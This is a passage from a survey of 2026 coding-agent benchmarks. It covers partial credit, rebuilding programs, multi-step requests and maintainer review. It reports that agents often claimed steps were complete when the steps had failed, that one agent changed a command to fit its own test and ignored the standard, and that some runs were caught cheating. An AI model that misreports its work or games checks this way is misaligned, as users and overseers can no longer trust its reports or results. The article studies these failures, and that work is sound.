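where K is the number of subtasks and w_k is the weight of subtask k. Some subtasks are simply right or wrong. Others have a sliding score, such as the share of game levels won, or full marks for a measurement close to the correct value and fewer as the error grows. The weights are equal by default, but the designers can give the final goal more. They also give little weight to the simple checks that the agent can see. Most of the credit depends on hidden, harder inputs, with changes such as renamed fields, missing values or rotated images.

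Li and colleagues ran 17 models once on each task, 782 runs in all, and counted a task as solved if R was at least 0.95. Only 50 runs reached that level, while 241 scored below 0.05 and the other 491 fell in between. The best model, Grok 4.5, solved 13 of the 46 tasks (28.3%) but earned full credit on only nine (19.6%). Its average score was 0.51.

Partial credit is most useful for distinguishing among the weakest models. Ten of the 17 models never earned full credit, so a benchmark that counted only full credit would rank them equally. One of them, Kimi K2.6, solved no tasks even when a score of 0.95 counted as a solution, but it scored between 0.75 and 0.95 on five.

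The partial scores can also help designers find faulty tasks. Most unsolved runs hit the time limit, but in 14 the agent stopped by itself with a score of at least 0.75. Half of these were on a single task, where seven different models stopped between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left. Li and colleagues interpret such cases as overconfidence. The verifier may also have required something the instruction did not make clear, which would explain why so many models stopped at nearly the same point. Someone would have to read the task to find out, but with pass/fail scoring all seven runs would have scored zero, and designers would have had no reason to check it.

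FrontierSWE, from the company Proximal, allows far more time. It began in April 2026 with 17 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the September version has 34 and gives agents up to 20 hours on each. The tasks include rewriting the version-control program git in the language Zig, decoding speech from brain recordings and training a weather-forecasting model. Each run gets a score from 0 to 100%, and the main score is the average of five runs per task. The leaderboard also gives the best and worst of the five, which shows how much a user's result would depend on luck.

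A sliding score suits some of this work better than a pass mark, because no natural threshold makes a program fast enough, though such scores still tend to include a pass-or-fail check. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* describes a task the company helped design for FrontierSWE's first version, which asked agents to speed up part of an IBM language model. The verifier measured speed only if the new code's results matched a trusted reference. Most agents understood how the model worked, but their faster code often produced results too far from the reference. Only two runs came close to the speed of a hidden optimised version. Across the first version's tasks, agents worked for 11 hours on average and failed at nearly all of them.

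### Using an existing program as the answer key

For most large projects, someone has to work out what correct behaviour is and write tests for it. Several benchmarks avoid much of that labour by asking the agent to rebuild a program that already exists.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) has 200 tasks, each based on an open-source program. The programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The agent gets the finished program and its user documentation, and must write a new program, in any language, that behaves the same way. It can run the original as often as it likes, but it can't read the original's code or use the internet.

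Another AI agent made the tests by running the original on many inputs and recording the results. Yang and colleagues discarded any test that the original did not pass every time or that a dummy program could pass. The median task has 770 tests, and adding more is easy because the original's output for any new input is the correct one.

This method removes most of the mismatches between instructions and tests that damaged SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. If a test expects a particular error message, the agent can run the same command and see the message. The tests also don't depend on the names of functions inside the new program. NL2Repo-Bench, an earlier benchmark of building from scratch, leaves the agent fewer design decisions. Yang and colleagues explain that it gives the agent a written description of the expected structure and lets it create the files and folders, but fixes the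 functions and classes in advance.

Yang and colleagues tested nine models in May 2026, and none passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Most attempts used very little of the six hours or 1,000 steps allowed. The agents stopped by themselves before reaching either limit in 98.1% of runs, and Opus 4.7 cost an average of only $3.81 per program.

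Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is a similar benchmark with 25 programs and much larger budgets. METR funded it and helped develop it. Rein (2026) announced preliminary results in *MirrorCode* in April, and Epoch AI announced the full launch in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) in June. The agent can see about two thirds of the tests and run them at any time, but the rest are hidden. The verifier runs the new program in a separate environment without the original, and the output has to match exactly. The leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. One run on a large program, outside these limits, lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

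Epoch AI's best-known result is for gotree, a set of bioinformatics tools with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI believes a person without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only one on date annotations in a rarely used command. MirrorCode counts a task as solved only if every test passes, so gotree was not solved, although Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 466* that it was.

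The same model thus looks hopeless on ProgramBench and close to finishing weeks of work on MirrorCode. The two benchmarks use different programs, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the visible tests and the difference in spending probably explain much of the gap. An agent that can see 50 failing tests has an obvious next step, while a ProgramBench agent has to decide which behaviour to examine and when it has examined enough. That skill is worth measuring, but it differs from the ability to build a large program.

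Epoch AI warns against comparing even MirrorCode's own two sets of results, the leaderboard and the paper. The leaderboard uses only the 15 larger programs, each rebuilt in two languages, while the paper covers all 25, with more languages for the smaller ones and different limits.

All these programs are public or have public relatives, so models may have memorised the code. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others where they did show signs. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI does not rule out some effect. Yang and colleagues forced models to use a different programming language from the original. Scores fell for two Claude models but rose for all three GPT models, so the experiment did not settle how much memory had helped.

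### What the answer key leaves out

Yang and colleagues compare running the original program to asking a product manager questions. The comparison holds for questions such as what to print when a file is missing. But unlike a program, which has a definite response to every input, a product manager often has no answer yet. Managers also change their minds when they see a first version, or ask for incompatible things.

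Suppose a customer wants an app for splitting bills among friends. Someone has to decide whether the shares can be unequal, what happens when a friend leaves the group, and whether to handle several currencies. In a rebuilding task, the original developers have already made these decisions, and the agent only has to find out what they chose. It never has to decide whether a feature is worth building or which one to drop when time is short.

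SWE-Marathon's product clones have no single program to copy, but their instructions settle most of the questions that such a program would, which makes the results checkable. The chat task, for example, sets the number of servers, the port each one uses, and a five-second limit for messages to cross between servers when one component fails.

Exact matching can also penalize correct behavior. If the original program rounds a number wrongly, a replacement that rounds it correctly will fail any test that covers the case. Exact matching also misses any difference that does not appear in the output. Yang and colleagues point out that a rebuilt program could pass while running orders of magnitude slower than the original.

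### All-or-nothing against partial credit

The choice between full and partial credit can reverse a ranking. Imagine two agents that each attempt four tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Solve rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.55 |
| Agent B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% | 0.90 |

Agent A has the higher solve rate, which counts only finished work, but Agent B has the higher average score. Someone who wants to hand over a project and never look at it again should choose A, at least for work like the first two tasks. A team with an engineer free to finish each project might prefer B, if the missing tenth is easy to add. Lowering the pass mark from 1.0 to 0.9 would raise B's solve rate from zero to 100% without any change in its work.

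Pass rates and average scores also rank models differently in real results, though less dramatically. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between the two for their models, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't show how close a run came to passing, and it sets a standard that good professional work may not meet. Sumner's port of Bun went into use with 19 regressions, and the whole project would have scored zero if a hidden test had covered any one of them. All-or-nothing scoring also makes a benchmark very sensitive to faulty tests. If one test in a thousand, at random, wrongly rejects correct work, a task with 770 tests has a 54% chance of containing at least one such test. A strong agent could then fail half the tasks even though its work was correct. Rebuilding tasks are less exposed to this problem than most, because the agent can check what the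 original does.

A partial score doesn't show whether the result is usable. A compiler that passes 95% of its tests might fail only on rare features, or it might crash on every program above a certain size. The percentage also depends on how many tests each feature has. Yang and colleagues caution that their percentages don't reliably show how much of a program works, and that a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. Desai and colleagues also publish partial scores, but only for diagnosis, partly because a run that was caught cheating can still score high.

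Weighted subtasks are an attempt to correct for this, but somebody has to choose the weights. Take a payroll program with four subtasks, and two agents that have each done part of the work:

| Subtask | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the timesheets | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Writes payslips in the right format | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Prints a monthly summary | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Calculates the right pay in difficult cases | 0.2 | 0.9 |
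| **Score with equal weights** | **0.80** | **0.60** |
| **Score if the last subtask has weight 5** | **0.50** | **0.75** |

If all subtasks have equal weight, C wins with a program that looks complete but pays people the wrong amount in most of the difficult cases. If the last subtask counts five times as much as each of the others, D wins. Most employers would want the second set of weights, but for many projects the right weights are far less obvious. They depend on what the user needs and how hard each missing part would be to add.

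Equal weights are not neutral either, because the score then depends on how the designer divides the task. Splitting the payslip subtask into three raises its share of the score from a quarter to a half. Anyone who sees only the final score on a leaderboard accepts the designer's view of what matters in a payroll program, probably without knowing what that view is. Publishing the score for each subtask would let readers apply their own weights and check whether the ranking changes.

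## Sequences of requests on the agent's own code

A developer who gets a working program from an agent usually asks for something else next, such as another feature or a move to a newer framework. Multi-step SWE and similar benchmarks imitate this with a series of requests on the agent's own code, so early decisions affect later work. For example, Lua 5.1 has only one kind of number, so an agent writing an interpreter for it can reasonably treat every number as floating-point. Lua 5.3 adds a separate integer type, which changes the results of some calculations. An agent that spread its number handling over fifty files now has to change much more code than one that kept it in one place, but a test of the first version alone would have scored the two equally.

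### How Multi-step SWE works

The Lua interpreter is one of 69 tasks in Multi-step SWE, which Klavis AI released in November 2026. The tasks have 574 steps in all, and a typical task has eight. In 35 tasks the agent starts from an existing open-source codebase, and in the other 34 it starts from nothing or a bare skeleton. Zeng and colleagues divide the tasks into four families. The last column of the table gives the solve rate for all nine models they tested.

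| Family | Tasks | What each step asks for | Example | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 18 | Make the next group of functions faster without changing their output | The cryptography library BoringSSL | 15.0% |
| Migration | 13 | Move an old codebase to the next release of its framework or language and keep its behaviour | A web application, from Rails 4.0 to 8.1 | 13.9% |
| Feature implementation | 18 | Add what a real project added in a later release | A client for the anonymity network Tor, across 12 releases | 5.1% |
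| Version upgrade | 20 | Implement the next version of a standard or tool | A Lua interpreter, from 5.1 to 5.5 | 2.9% |

To avoid the mismatch between instructions and tests that damaged SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, the designers based every step on something that existed before the benchmark: a published specification, a project's release notes, or an old program whose behaviour they could record. The agent receives this material or a reference to it, and the designers built the verifier from it where possible. In the Lua 5.4 step, for example, the agent gets the official manual. The verifier runs the official Lua test suite, along with programs whose correct output the designers recorded from the standard interpreter.

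Verifiers test a program almost entirely from the outside, for example through its command line or network protocol. In two rounds of review, experts checked that each instruction covered what its verifier tests. The designers also looked for ways to pass their own verifiers without doing the work.

After each step, the verifier checks the new requirements and, in most tasks, retests older behaviour that should still hold. The step passes only if every check passes. An optimisation step must also achieve a larger speedup than the designers' solution. When a step fails, the agent still gets the next request and may repair the earlier fault, but the run can no longer count as solved.

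### What nine models achieved

Zeng and colleagues ran each model four times on every task.

| Model | Steps passed | Solve rate | Tasks solved at least once in four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% | 21.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 15.9% |
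| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8% | 6.5% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 24.4% | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 22.1% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks, including 16 of the 20 version upgrades, were not solved by any model. The overall ranking depends on how many tasks come from each family. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 45.8% of its optimisation runs, 11 percentage points more than Claude Opus 5.5, but only 1.3% of its version-upgrade runs. It would have ranked first overall if there had been a few more optimisation tasks.

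Steps in different families also fail for different reasons. In 88.2% of the optimisation steps that failed, the code gave correct results but was not fast enough. An agent that makes a function six times faster gets no credit if the designers' version is seven times faster, although many users would be happy with either. When a version upgrade fails, the program usually does something wrong.

To find out why agents stopped, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 read the final messages from 2,157 steps without seeing which model had written them or whether the step had passed. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway. It gave lack of time as the reason in only 3%, and the remaining 19% had no final report. Most failed steps ended well before the time limit.

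Users therefore learn very little from an agent's report that it has completed a step. Steps failed 65% of the time overall, and still failed 57% of the time when the agent reported completion and named no problem. Reports from Claude Opus 5.5 were more useful, since its steps failed 43% of the time overall but only 26% when it reported no problem.

Many agents had tested their work only against their own understanding of the task. One run on a page-layout task passed all the public tests but gave the wrong size to "floats", which are boxes that text wraps around. The public tests included two layouts with floats, and the hidden tests included 22. In another task, Qwen 3.8 Max swapped the arguments of a mail command to match a test it had written, although the official standard was in its workspace. In a third, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's program returned "not a number" where the documentation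 required zero, and the agent accepted the result because the code from the previous release did the same. This last mistake is a particular danger in long sessions, because the more code an agent inherits, the more old faults it can mistake for correct behaviour.

Successful runs of the same steps more often used an independent check. On a task about encrypted connections, one run found a public test suite in the local package store, built it, and fixed the bugs it revealed. On a migration task, another run compared the new application with the original, noticed a difference after an upgrade, and reversed the upgrade.

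### The arithmetic of accumulation

A task with many steps is hard to complete even if no step is especially hard. If an agent passes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it passes n steps in a row with probability pⁿ. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of its steps, and a typical task has eight. If the steps were independent, it would solve about 1% of tasks (0.568⁸ ≈ 0.011). It actually solved 18.5%, so its passes must be concentrated in certain runs.

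The clustering is easy to see in one task, where the agent implements the rules for executing Ethereum transactions and updates them through 14 versions. The nine models made 36 runs in total. Between 13 and 16 runs passed each of the first seven steps, but only 6, 3 and 6 passed the last three. If the steps were independent, multiplying the 14 pass rates would give a run about a one in 30 million chance of passing every step. Three runs passed every step, and they were the only runs that passed the thirteenth.

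Zeng and colleagues also found that agents passed 70.2% of the steps that came right after a pass and 14.1% of those that came right after a failure. The same gap can appear when steps have no effect on one another, so it doesn't prove that one mistake ruins the code for the next step.

In a hypothetical set of 100 pairings of a model with a task, 40 are well suited, and the model passes each step with a probability of 80%. In the other 60, the probability is 5%. Each step is an independent draw. On the first step, 32 of the well-suited pairings and 3 of the others pass, for a total of 35. About 26 of those 35 (74%) also pass the second step, and about 9 of the 65 that failed the first step (14%) pass the second. These figures are very close to the real ones, even though no error carries over from one step to the next. Over eight steps, 6.7% of runs in this example would pass everything,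 while the nine models' real solve rates average 8.7%.

Differences between tasks and between models could therefore produce most of the clustering, but they don't explain why success declines during a task. Across all models, the share of steps passed falls from 40.7% in the first fifth of a task to 27.8% in the last fifth, whereas in the example it would stay at 35%. Faults may be building up in the code. Later steps may also be harder, as they seem to be in the Ethereum task, where the last three versions add difficult cryptography. The scoring contributes too, because most verifiers retest old behaviour, so an unrepaired fault can cause a later step to fail even if the agent does all the new work correctly.

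### Starting each step from a reference solution

To separate these causes, a tester can run each step twice with the same agent, once on the agent's own code and once on a reference solution to all the earlier steps. The agent will do badly on the later steps in both conditions if those steps are harder, but will do better on the reference code if faults in its earlier code are the cause. Zeng and colleagues plan this experiment but have not yet run it.

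*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) links 304 bugs from SWE-bench and similar datasets into 100 chains, nearly all of them three bugs long, in which the fixes touch the same parts of a project. Across seven models and three ways of managing a long conversation, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from the code left by their own earlier fixes.

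Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 60% of the first bugs in both conditions. It fixed 72% of the third bugs when it started from correct code but only 24% when it started from its own code, so the later bugs were no harder in themselves. Letting agents keep the conversation from earlier bugs barely helped, raising the average from 36.5% to 36.9%.

Jin and colleagues then looked at the second and third bugs that agents had failed to fix when working on their own code. In 48% of cases, the same agent had fixed the same bug when it started from correct code. Some of these differences will be due to chance, since runs vary. Where the researchers could trace the failure to one file, the earlier fix had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much.

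Their example of too small a change shows a weakness in the experiment. In the medical-imaging project MONAI, the original developers fixed a bug by editing five files. The agent edited only the two that the issue named, and a test for a later bug failed because it relied on changes in the other three, which nobody had asked the agent to make. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements that the earlier issues never stated. Starting from the reference solution provides code that meets these requirements as well as removing the agent's mistakes, so the 22-point gap overstates the harm from bad code. Multi-step SWE should have less of this problem, since its verifiers test programs mainly from the outside.

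Other comparisons had similar results. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two conditions on 98 milestones from the histories of seven projects. According to *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), agents scored roughly 80% or higher when they attempted each milestone separately, starting from the project's official code, while the best agent working continuously scored 38.03%. These scores balance new features against broken old ones, so they are not solve rates. One agent's score on the machine-learning library scikit-learn fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on tasks of 5 to 15 rounds and found that single-round results can rank models differently from whole-session results. A buyer who planned to use an agent for weeks on one codebase could therefore choose the wrong one from a benchmark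 of separate tasks.

### Many small requests or a few large ones

These benchmarks range from Multi-step SWE, with about eight large requests per task, to Amazon's StaminaBench, with up to 100 small ones. In *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the agent first builds a web server that stores a few kinds of record, such as users and orders. Each later request combines five changes, such as renaming a field or adding a count of orders. A program generates the requests and the matching tests, so the sequence can be any length and no language model has to write or check the tests. The score is the number of requests the agent completes before its first failure.

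Among the seven open-weight models tested, the best combination of model and harness, GLM-5 in a simple harness called Mini-SWE, completed only 6.2 requests on average. Many failures occurred because the agent ignored a rule in the instructions, for example by accepting an empty value in a field that did not allow one. The instructions stayed in the agent's folder, so it could have reread them at any time.

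When Sobal and colleagues showed agents the detailed test errors and allowed two retries per request, GLM-5's average in the OpenCode harness rose from 4.5 requests to 57. Because the score depends on when the agent first fails, small improvements in reliability can raise it a lot. If every request is equally hard, an average of 4.5 corresponds to passing about 82% of requests, and an average of 57 to nearly 99%. When agents learned only that some test had failed, GLM-5 completed 10.7 requests. Few users can send back a precise list of everything that is wrong, so the 57 figure mostly applies to teams that already have thorough tests.

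StaminaBench is a good test of whether an agent keeps following the rules, but it covers only one kind of program, and no single request requires much design. Real software releases contain more varied work. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) contains 48 tasks built from them. The agent gets one version of a Python project and the release notes for the next, and has to make all the changes. The reference solutions edit 21 files on average. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 25% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9%, compared with its 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

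Le and colleagues also give partial credit through Fix Rate, the share of tests for new behaviour that the agent's code passes. The score falls to zero if any test of old behaviour fails. Although SWE-EVO is about how software changes over time, every task starts from an official release. The agent never has to build on its own earlier code, so a low score may simply mean that one release is a lot of work to do at once.

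*SWE-Chain* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses releases but links them. Its 12 chains contain 155 upgrades to nine Python packages, and each upgrade starts from the code the agent produced in the previous one. The agent begins a new conversation for each upgrade and can make one correction if the code fails to load or run properly. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, passed 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour, and the average across nine agents was 44.8%.

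The wording of the requests had a large effect on how many old tests the agent broke. Using one chain of upgrades to the testing tool pytest, Lam and colleagues compared a bare description of each problem with one that added the expected behaviour and the limits on what to change. Claude Opus 4.7 passed a similar share of new tests with both, 62.6% with the bare description and 66.1% with the fuller one. But with the bare description it broke about 12 old tests for every new test it passed, compared with about one for every seven new tests with the fuller description. A vague request can therefore be part of the reason an agent breaks old features.

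*LOOPSBENCH* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines a single long assignment with many separate checks. It splits 112 projects from university courses, open-source histories and series of research papers into more than 5,300 units, and records which units depend on which. The agent gets all the requirements at the start and can work in any order. As it works, a verifier regularly copies its code and tests each unit once the units it depends on have passed. Finished units stay under test, so the benchmark also records when the agent breaks something that used to work.

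The best agent solved 17.0% of the LoopsBench tasks in one stretch and 25.0% when an outer program kept sending it back to unfinished work. An agent can have a low regression rate because it completed little. Agents using the mini-swe-agent harness had a rate of 0.24%, against 7.11% for Claude Code, because they had completed far fewer units that could break. SlopCodeBench also has agents extend their own programs, mainly to study how the quality of the code declines.

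These benchmarks would give very different scores to the same mistake. Suppose an agent breaks a program's login page on the third of eight requests, never repairs it, and does everything else correctly. In StaminaBench, the run would end at the third request, with two passed. In Multi-step SWE, the agent would probably fail steps three through eight, because most verifiers keep testing old behaviour. In SWE-Chain, the broken tests would count against it once, because each upgrade is compared with the agent's own previous version. A team whose users can't log in might prefer the harsher scores, but the SWE-Chain method better measures how much of the other work was good.

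### What a long evaluation adds to a short one

In the position paper *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng and colleagues at Tencent ask whether long benchmarks reveal anything that short tasks would not have predicted. They argue that a lower success rate on long tasks cannot answer this, because more steps bring more chances to fail. They propose predicting the result of a long task from short ones and measuring how far the actual result differs from the prediction.

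The tester first divides the task into stages, each with its own check. The agent then attempts every stage from a prepared starting point where the earlier stages are already complete. If it passes stage i with probability qᵢ, the predicted chance of completing all n stages is

P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

The tester also runs the same agent through the whole task in the normal way and measures how often it succeeds, P_observed. The "horizon residual" is the natural logarithm of the ratio between them:

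Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed).

Suppose an agent must make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it starts from a prepared state. The predicted success rate for all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the agent completes 41% of the full tasks, the residual is zero and the long test adds no information to the short ones. If it completes only 10%, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, and the agent completes about a quarter as many tasks as predicted. A negative residual would mean it does better than predicted in the long session, perhaps because it repairs its own code more reliably.

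The residual doesn't explain the difference. The agent's code may have become hard to work with, or a long conversation may have distracted it. Finding out requires experiments that change one thing at a time, for example by clearing the conversation but keeping the code. A simple correlation can mislead. Peng and colleagues report that none of the 71 SWE-Marathon runs in which the harness compacted the conversation passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compaction may have caused the failures, or runs that were already in trouble may have gone on long enough to need it.

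The prediction also depends on how the tester divides the task and prepares the starting points. A prepared codebase may reveal how to organise the solution, and it forces an agent that would have chosen another valid design to work with the reference one. Peng and colleagues therefore want testers to publish these choices in advance, try several reasonable versions, and draw a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign in all of them.

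Long tasks also make the residual expensive to measure precisely. With 50 attempts at each of the four repairs and 50 full runs, the paper's approximate error formula gives a 95% range for the residual of about 0.5 to 2.3, which means the agent could be doing 1.7 to 10 times worse than predicted. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the full runs, which are also the most expensive to repeat. If no full run succeeds, the residual cannot be calculated, and this would happen for most tasks in Multi-step SWE.

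Peng and colleagues compare nine earlier studies and find that none carried out the whole procedure. They conclude that long benchmarks show how agents perform on long tasks, which is worth knowing in itself, but do not yet show that length causes a special kind of failure.

ChainSWE has been counted among the studies without a combined prediction, but its published results allow one. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of the chains when they started each bug from correct code, and in 17.0% when they worked on their own code throughout. The residual is ln(20.0/17.0), or about 0.16. This estimate is rough because it averages many agents on the same 100 chains and nobody specified the calculation beforehand. Still, the residual is surprisingly small next to the fall in the share of bugs fixed, from 58.9% to 36.5%.

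The two results are compatible because a chain counts as solved only if the agent fixes every bug. If an agent fails to fix the first bug, working on its own faulty code may cause it to fail on the next two, but the chain has already failed. Agents that had fixed every bug so far fixed the next one almost as often as agents starting from the reference solution. Over three bugs, then, most of the harm came after failures that the tests had already caught, and there is little sign of hidden damage in code that passed. Hidden damage may well matter more over eight large steps or 100 small ones. But for a chain of any length, a solve rate that requires every step to pass does not measure how well an agent recovers from its own mistakes, which matters a great deal to anyone who keeps using the agent after it makes one.

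## What counts as a good result beyond passing tests

Giving an agent a sequence of requests shows whether its code still passes tests after several rounds of changes. The developers who take over the code also have to read it, extend it and deal with anything the agent broke. Tests cover only part of this, and researchers have tried several ways to measure the rest.

### Five definitions and one patch

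Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to make delivery free on orders over £50. The shop keeps all its special offers in one part of the code, but the agent overlooks it and adds the rule to the checkout page, with a copy in the code that emails invoices. To get the program running, it also upgrades several libraries, including the one that prints postage labels. The hidden tests place one order for £60 and one for £40, and check the delivery charge on each.

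| A good result means that | Does the patch qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden tests pass | Yes | Both orders get the expected charge |
| A maintainer would accept the code | No | The rule is in the wrong place, and there are two copies of it |
| The next change is easy to make | No | If the limit drops to £40 and a developer edits only one copy, some invoices will be wrong |
| The user got what was wanted | Partly | The owner meant domestic orders, but overseas parcels now go free too |
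| Nothing else was damaged | No | The warehouse can't print labels |

A good patch can also fail the tests, as happened with the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. For example, a patch that the owner and the maintainer would both be happy with could fail because it shows the charge as "Free" where a test expects "£0.00".

The definition that matters most depends on what happens to the code afterwards. If the owner plans to close the site next month, a second copy of the rule does little harm. Some definitions also take longer to apply than others. Tests can be run in minutes, but a developer has to make the next change to find out how easy it is, and damage may stay hidden until a customer complains, as some of the regressions in Bun's port did.

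### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a full review of the same code. METR took 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, that had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each to resolve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues without seeing the tests, and its code passed all of the original developer's tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand, looking for faults in the core functionality, missing tests or documentation, formatting errors, and other problems such as hard-to-read code.

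None of the 15 was ready to merge, and every one had at least three of the five problems. Four had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting errors, and one did not do its main job correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four ready to merge. That is about a third of the time the original work took, so the agent's code was still useful. METR calls the estimates very rough, and the reviewers were not maintainers of the projects.

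METR (2026) fixed several of these weaknesses in a larger study. It paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that five models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI, and asked them to overlook missing tests, the most common fault in the earlier study. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before.

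The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treated this as the practical maximum and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower in maintainer review than on the tests, compared with 34.9 points lower without it. The adjusted gap could still be too high or too low. For example, some maintainers may have recognised the human patches and accepted them for that reason. In that case, the practical maximum is below 68% and the gap is smaller than 24.2 points.

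Besides rejecting patches for their style, the maintainers rejected some that passed the tests but did not fix the reported problem, and others that broke unrelated code. METR also tried a softer standard that counted a patch if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being ready. The models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

METR's time-horizon estimates suggest that the gap varies enough between models that tests do not rank them correctly.

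| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by tests but joint last by maintainers' decisions, mainly because maintainers found more problems with the quality of its code. The individual figures are unreliable, since SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks and METR had to extrapolate. The gap between the two measures varied by project, from 18.3 points on scikit-learn to 43.1 on pytest, so subtracting a fixed amount from a test score won't correct it.

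The study has limits that matter for long sessions. Each agent submitted its work once, without feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise a patch after review, so METR does not conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. The human patches also changed only about 17 lines on average, and a reviewer will find more to object to in a change of several thousand lines.

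Counting how many of an agent's pull requests real projects merge would take much less work, but a merge does not prove that anyone judged the code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 merged pull requests by agents in May and June 2026, all from projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars on GitHub. No human had reviewed 44.3% of them. Half of those from OpenAI's Codex were merged within 11 minutes.

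### Whether the next change is easy

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens to code as an agent keeps extending it, using 36 problems with 196 steps in all. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific code throughout the first version will have to redo much of it. The instructions describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the design itself. At each step it gets the code from the previous step, but not the earlier conversation or any tests.

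Besides running hidden tests, Orlanski and colleagues calculate two scores for the code. The first, structural erosion, measures how much of the program's complexity is in overcomplicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a function, which grows by one with each "if" or loop. Each function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code).

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one function of 36 lines with complexity 12, and six functions of 16 lines with complexity 3. The large function has a mass of 12 × √36 = 72. The small ones have a mass of 3 × √16 = 12 each, or 72 together, so the erosion is 72 / 144 = 0.5.

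The second score, verbosity, is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

None of the 15 models completed a whole problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of the steps. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In a typical case, the main function of a program written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. The model had written an almost identical pair of branches for each of seven options instead of one helper function to handle them all.

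To find out whether this is normal, Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same scores for 473 open-source Python projects. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the human projects, and average verbosity was 0.44 and 0.19, respectively. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects. It rose about five times as fast in the agents' code, comparing the agents' rate per step with the human projects' rate per sampled commit.

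The levels are easier to interpret than the rates, because a step in SlopCodeBench adds a substantial feature to a small new program, while one commit to a large old project barely changes its average. Even the levels are not a direct measure of quality. Human projects with more than 10,000 stars had slightly higher erosion than hobby projects with fewer than 100 (0.37 against 0.33). The difference would probably go the other way if low erosion reliably indicated good engineering.

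An experiment by Orlanski and colleagues gives a better idea of how much the scores matter. They gave three models a list of bad habits to avoid and compared the results with those from a plain prompt. In the table, each arrow points from the plain-prompt figure to the figure with the list.

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Steps that passed all tests | Steps that passed the tests of new behaviour |
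|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | 26.0% → 23.5% |
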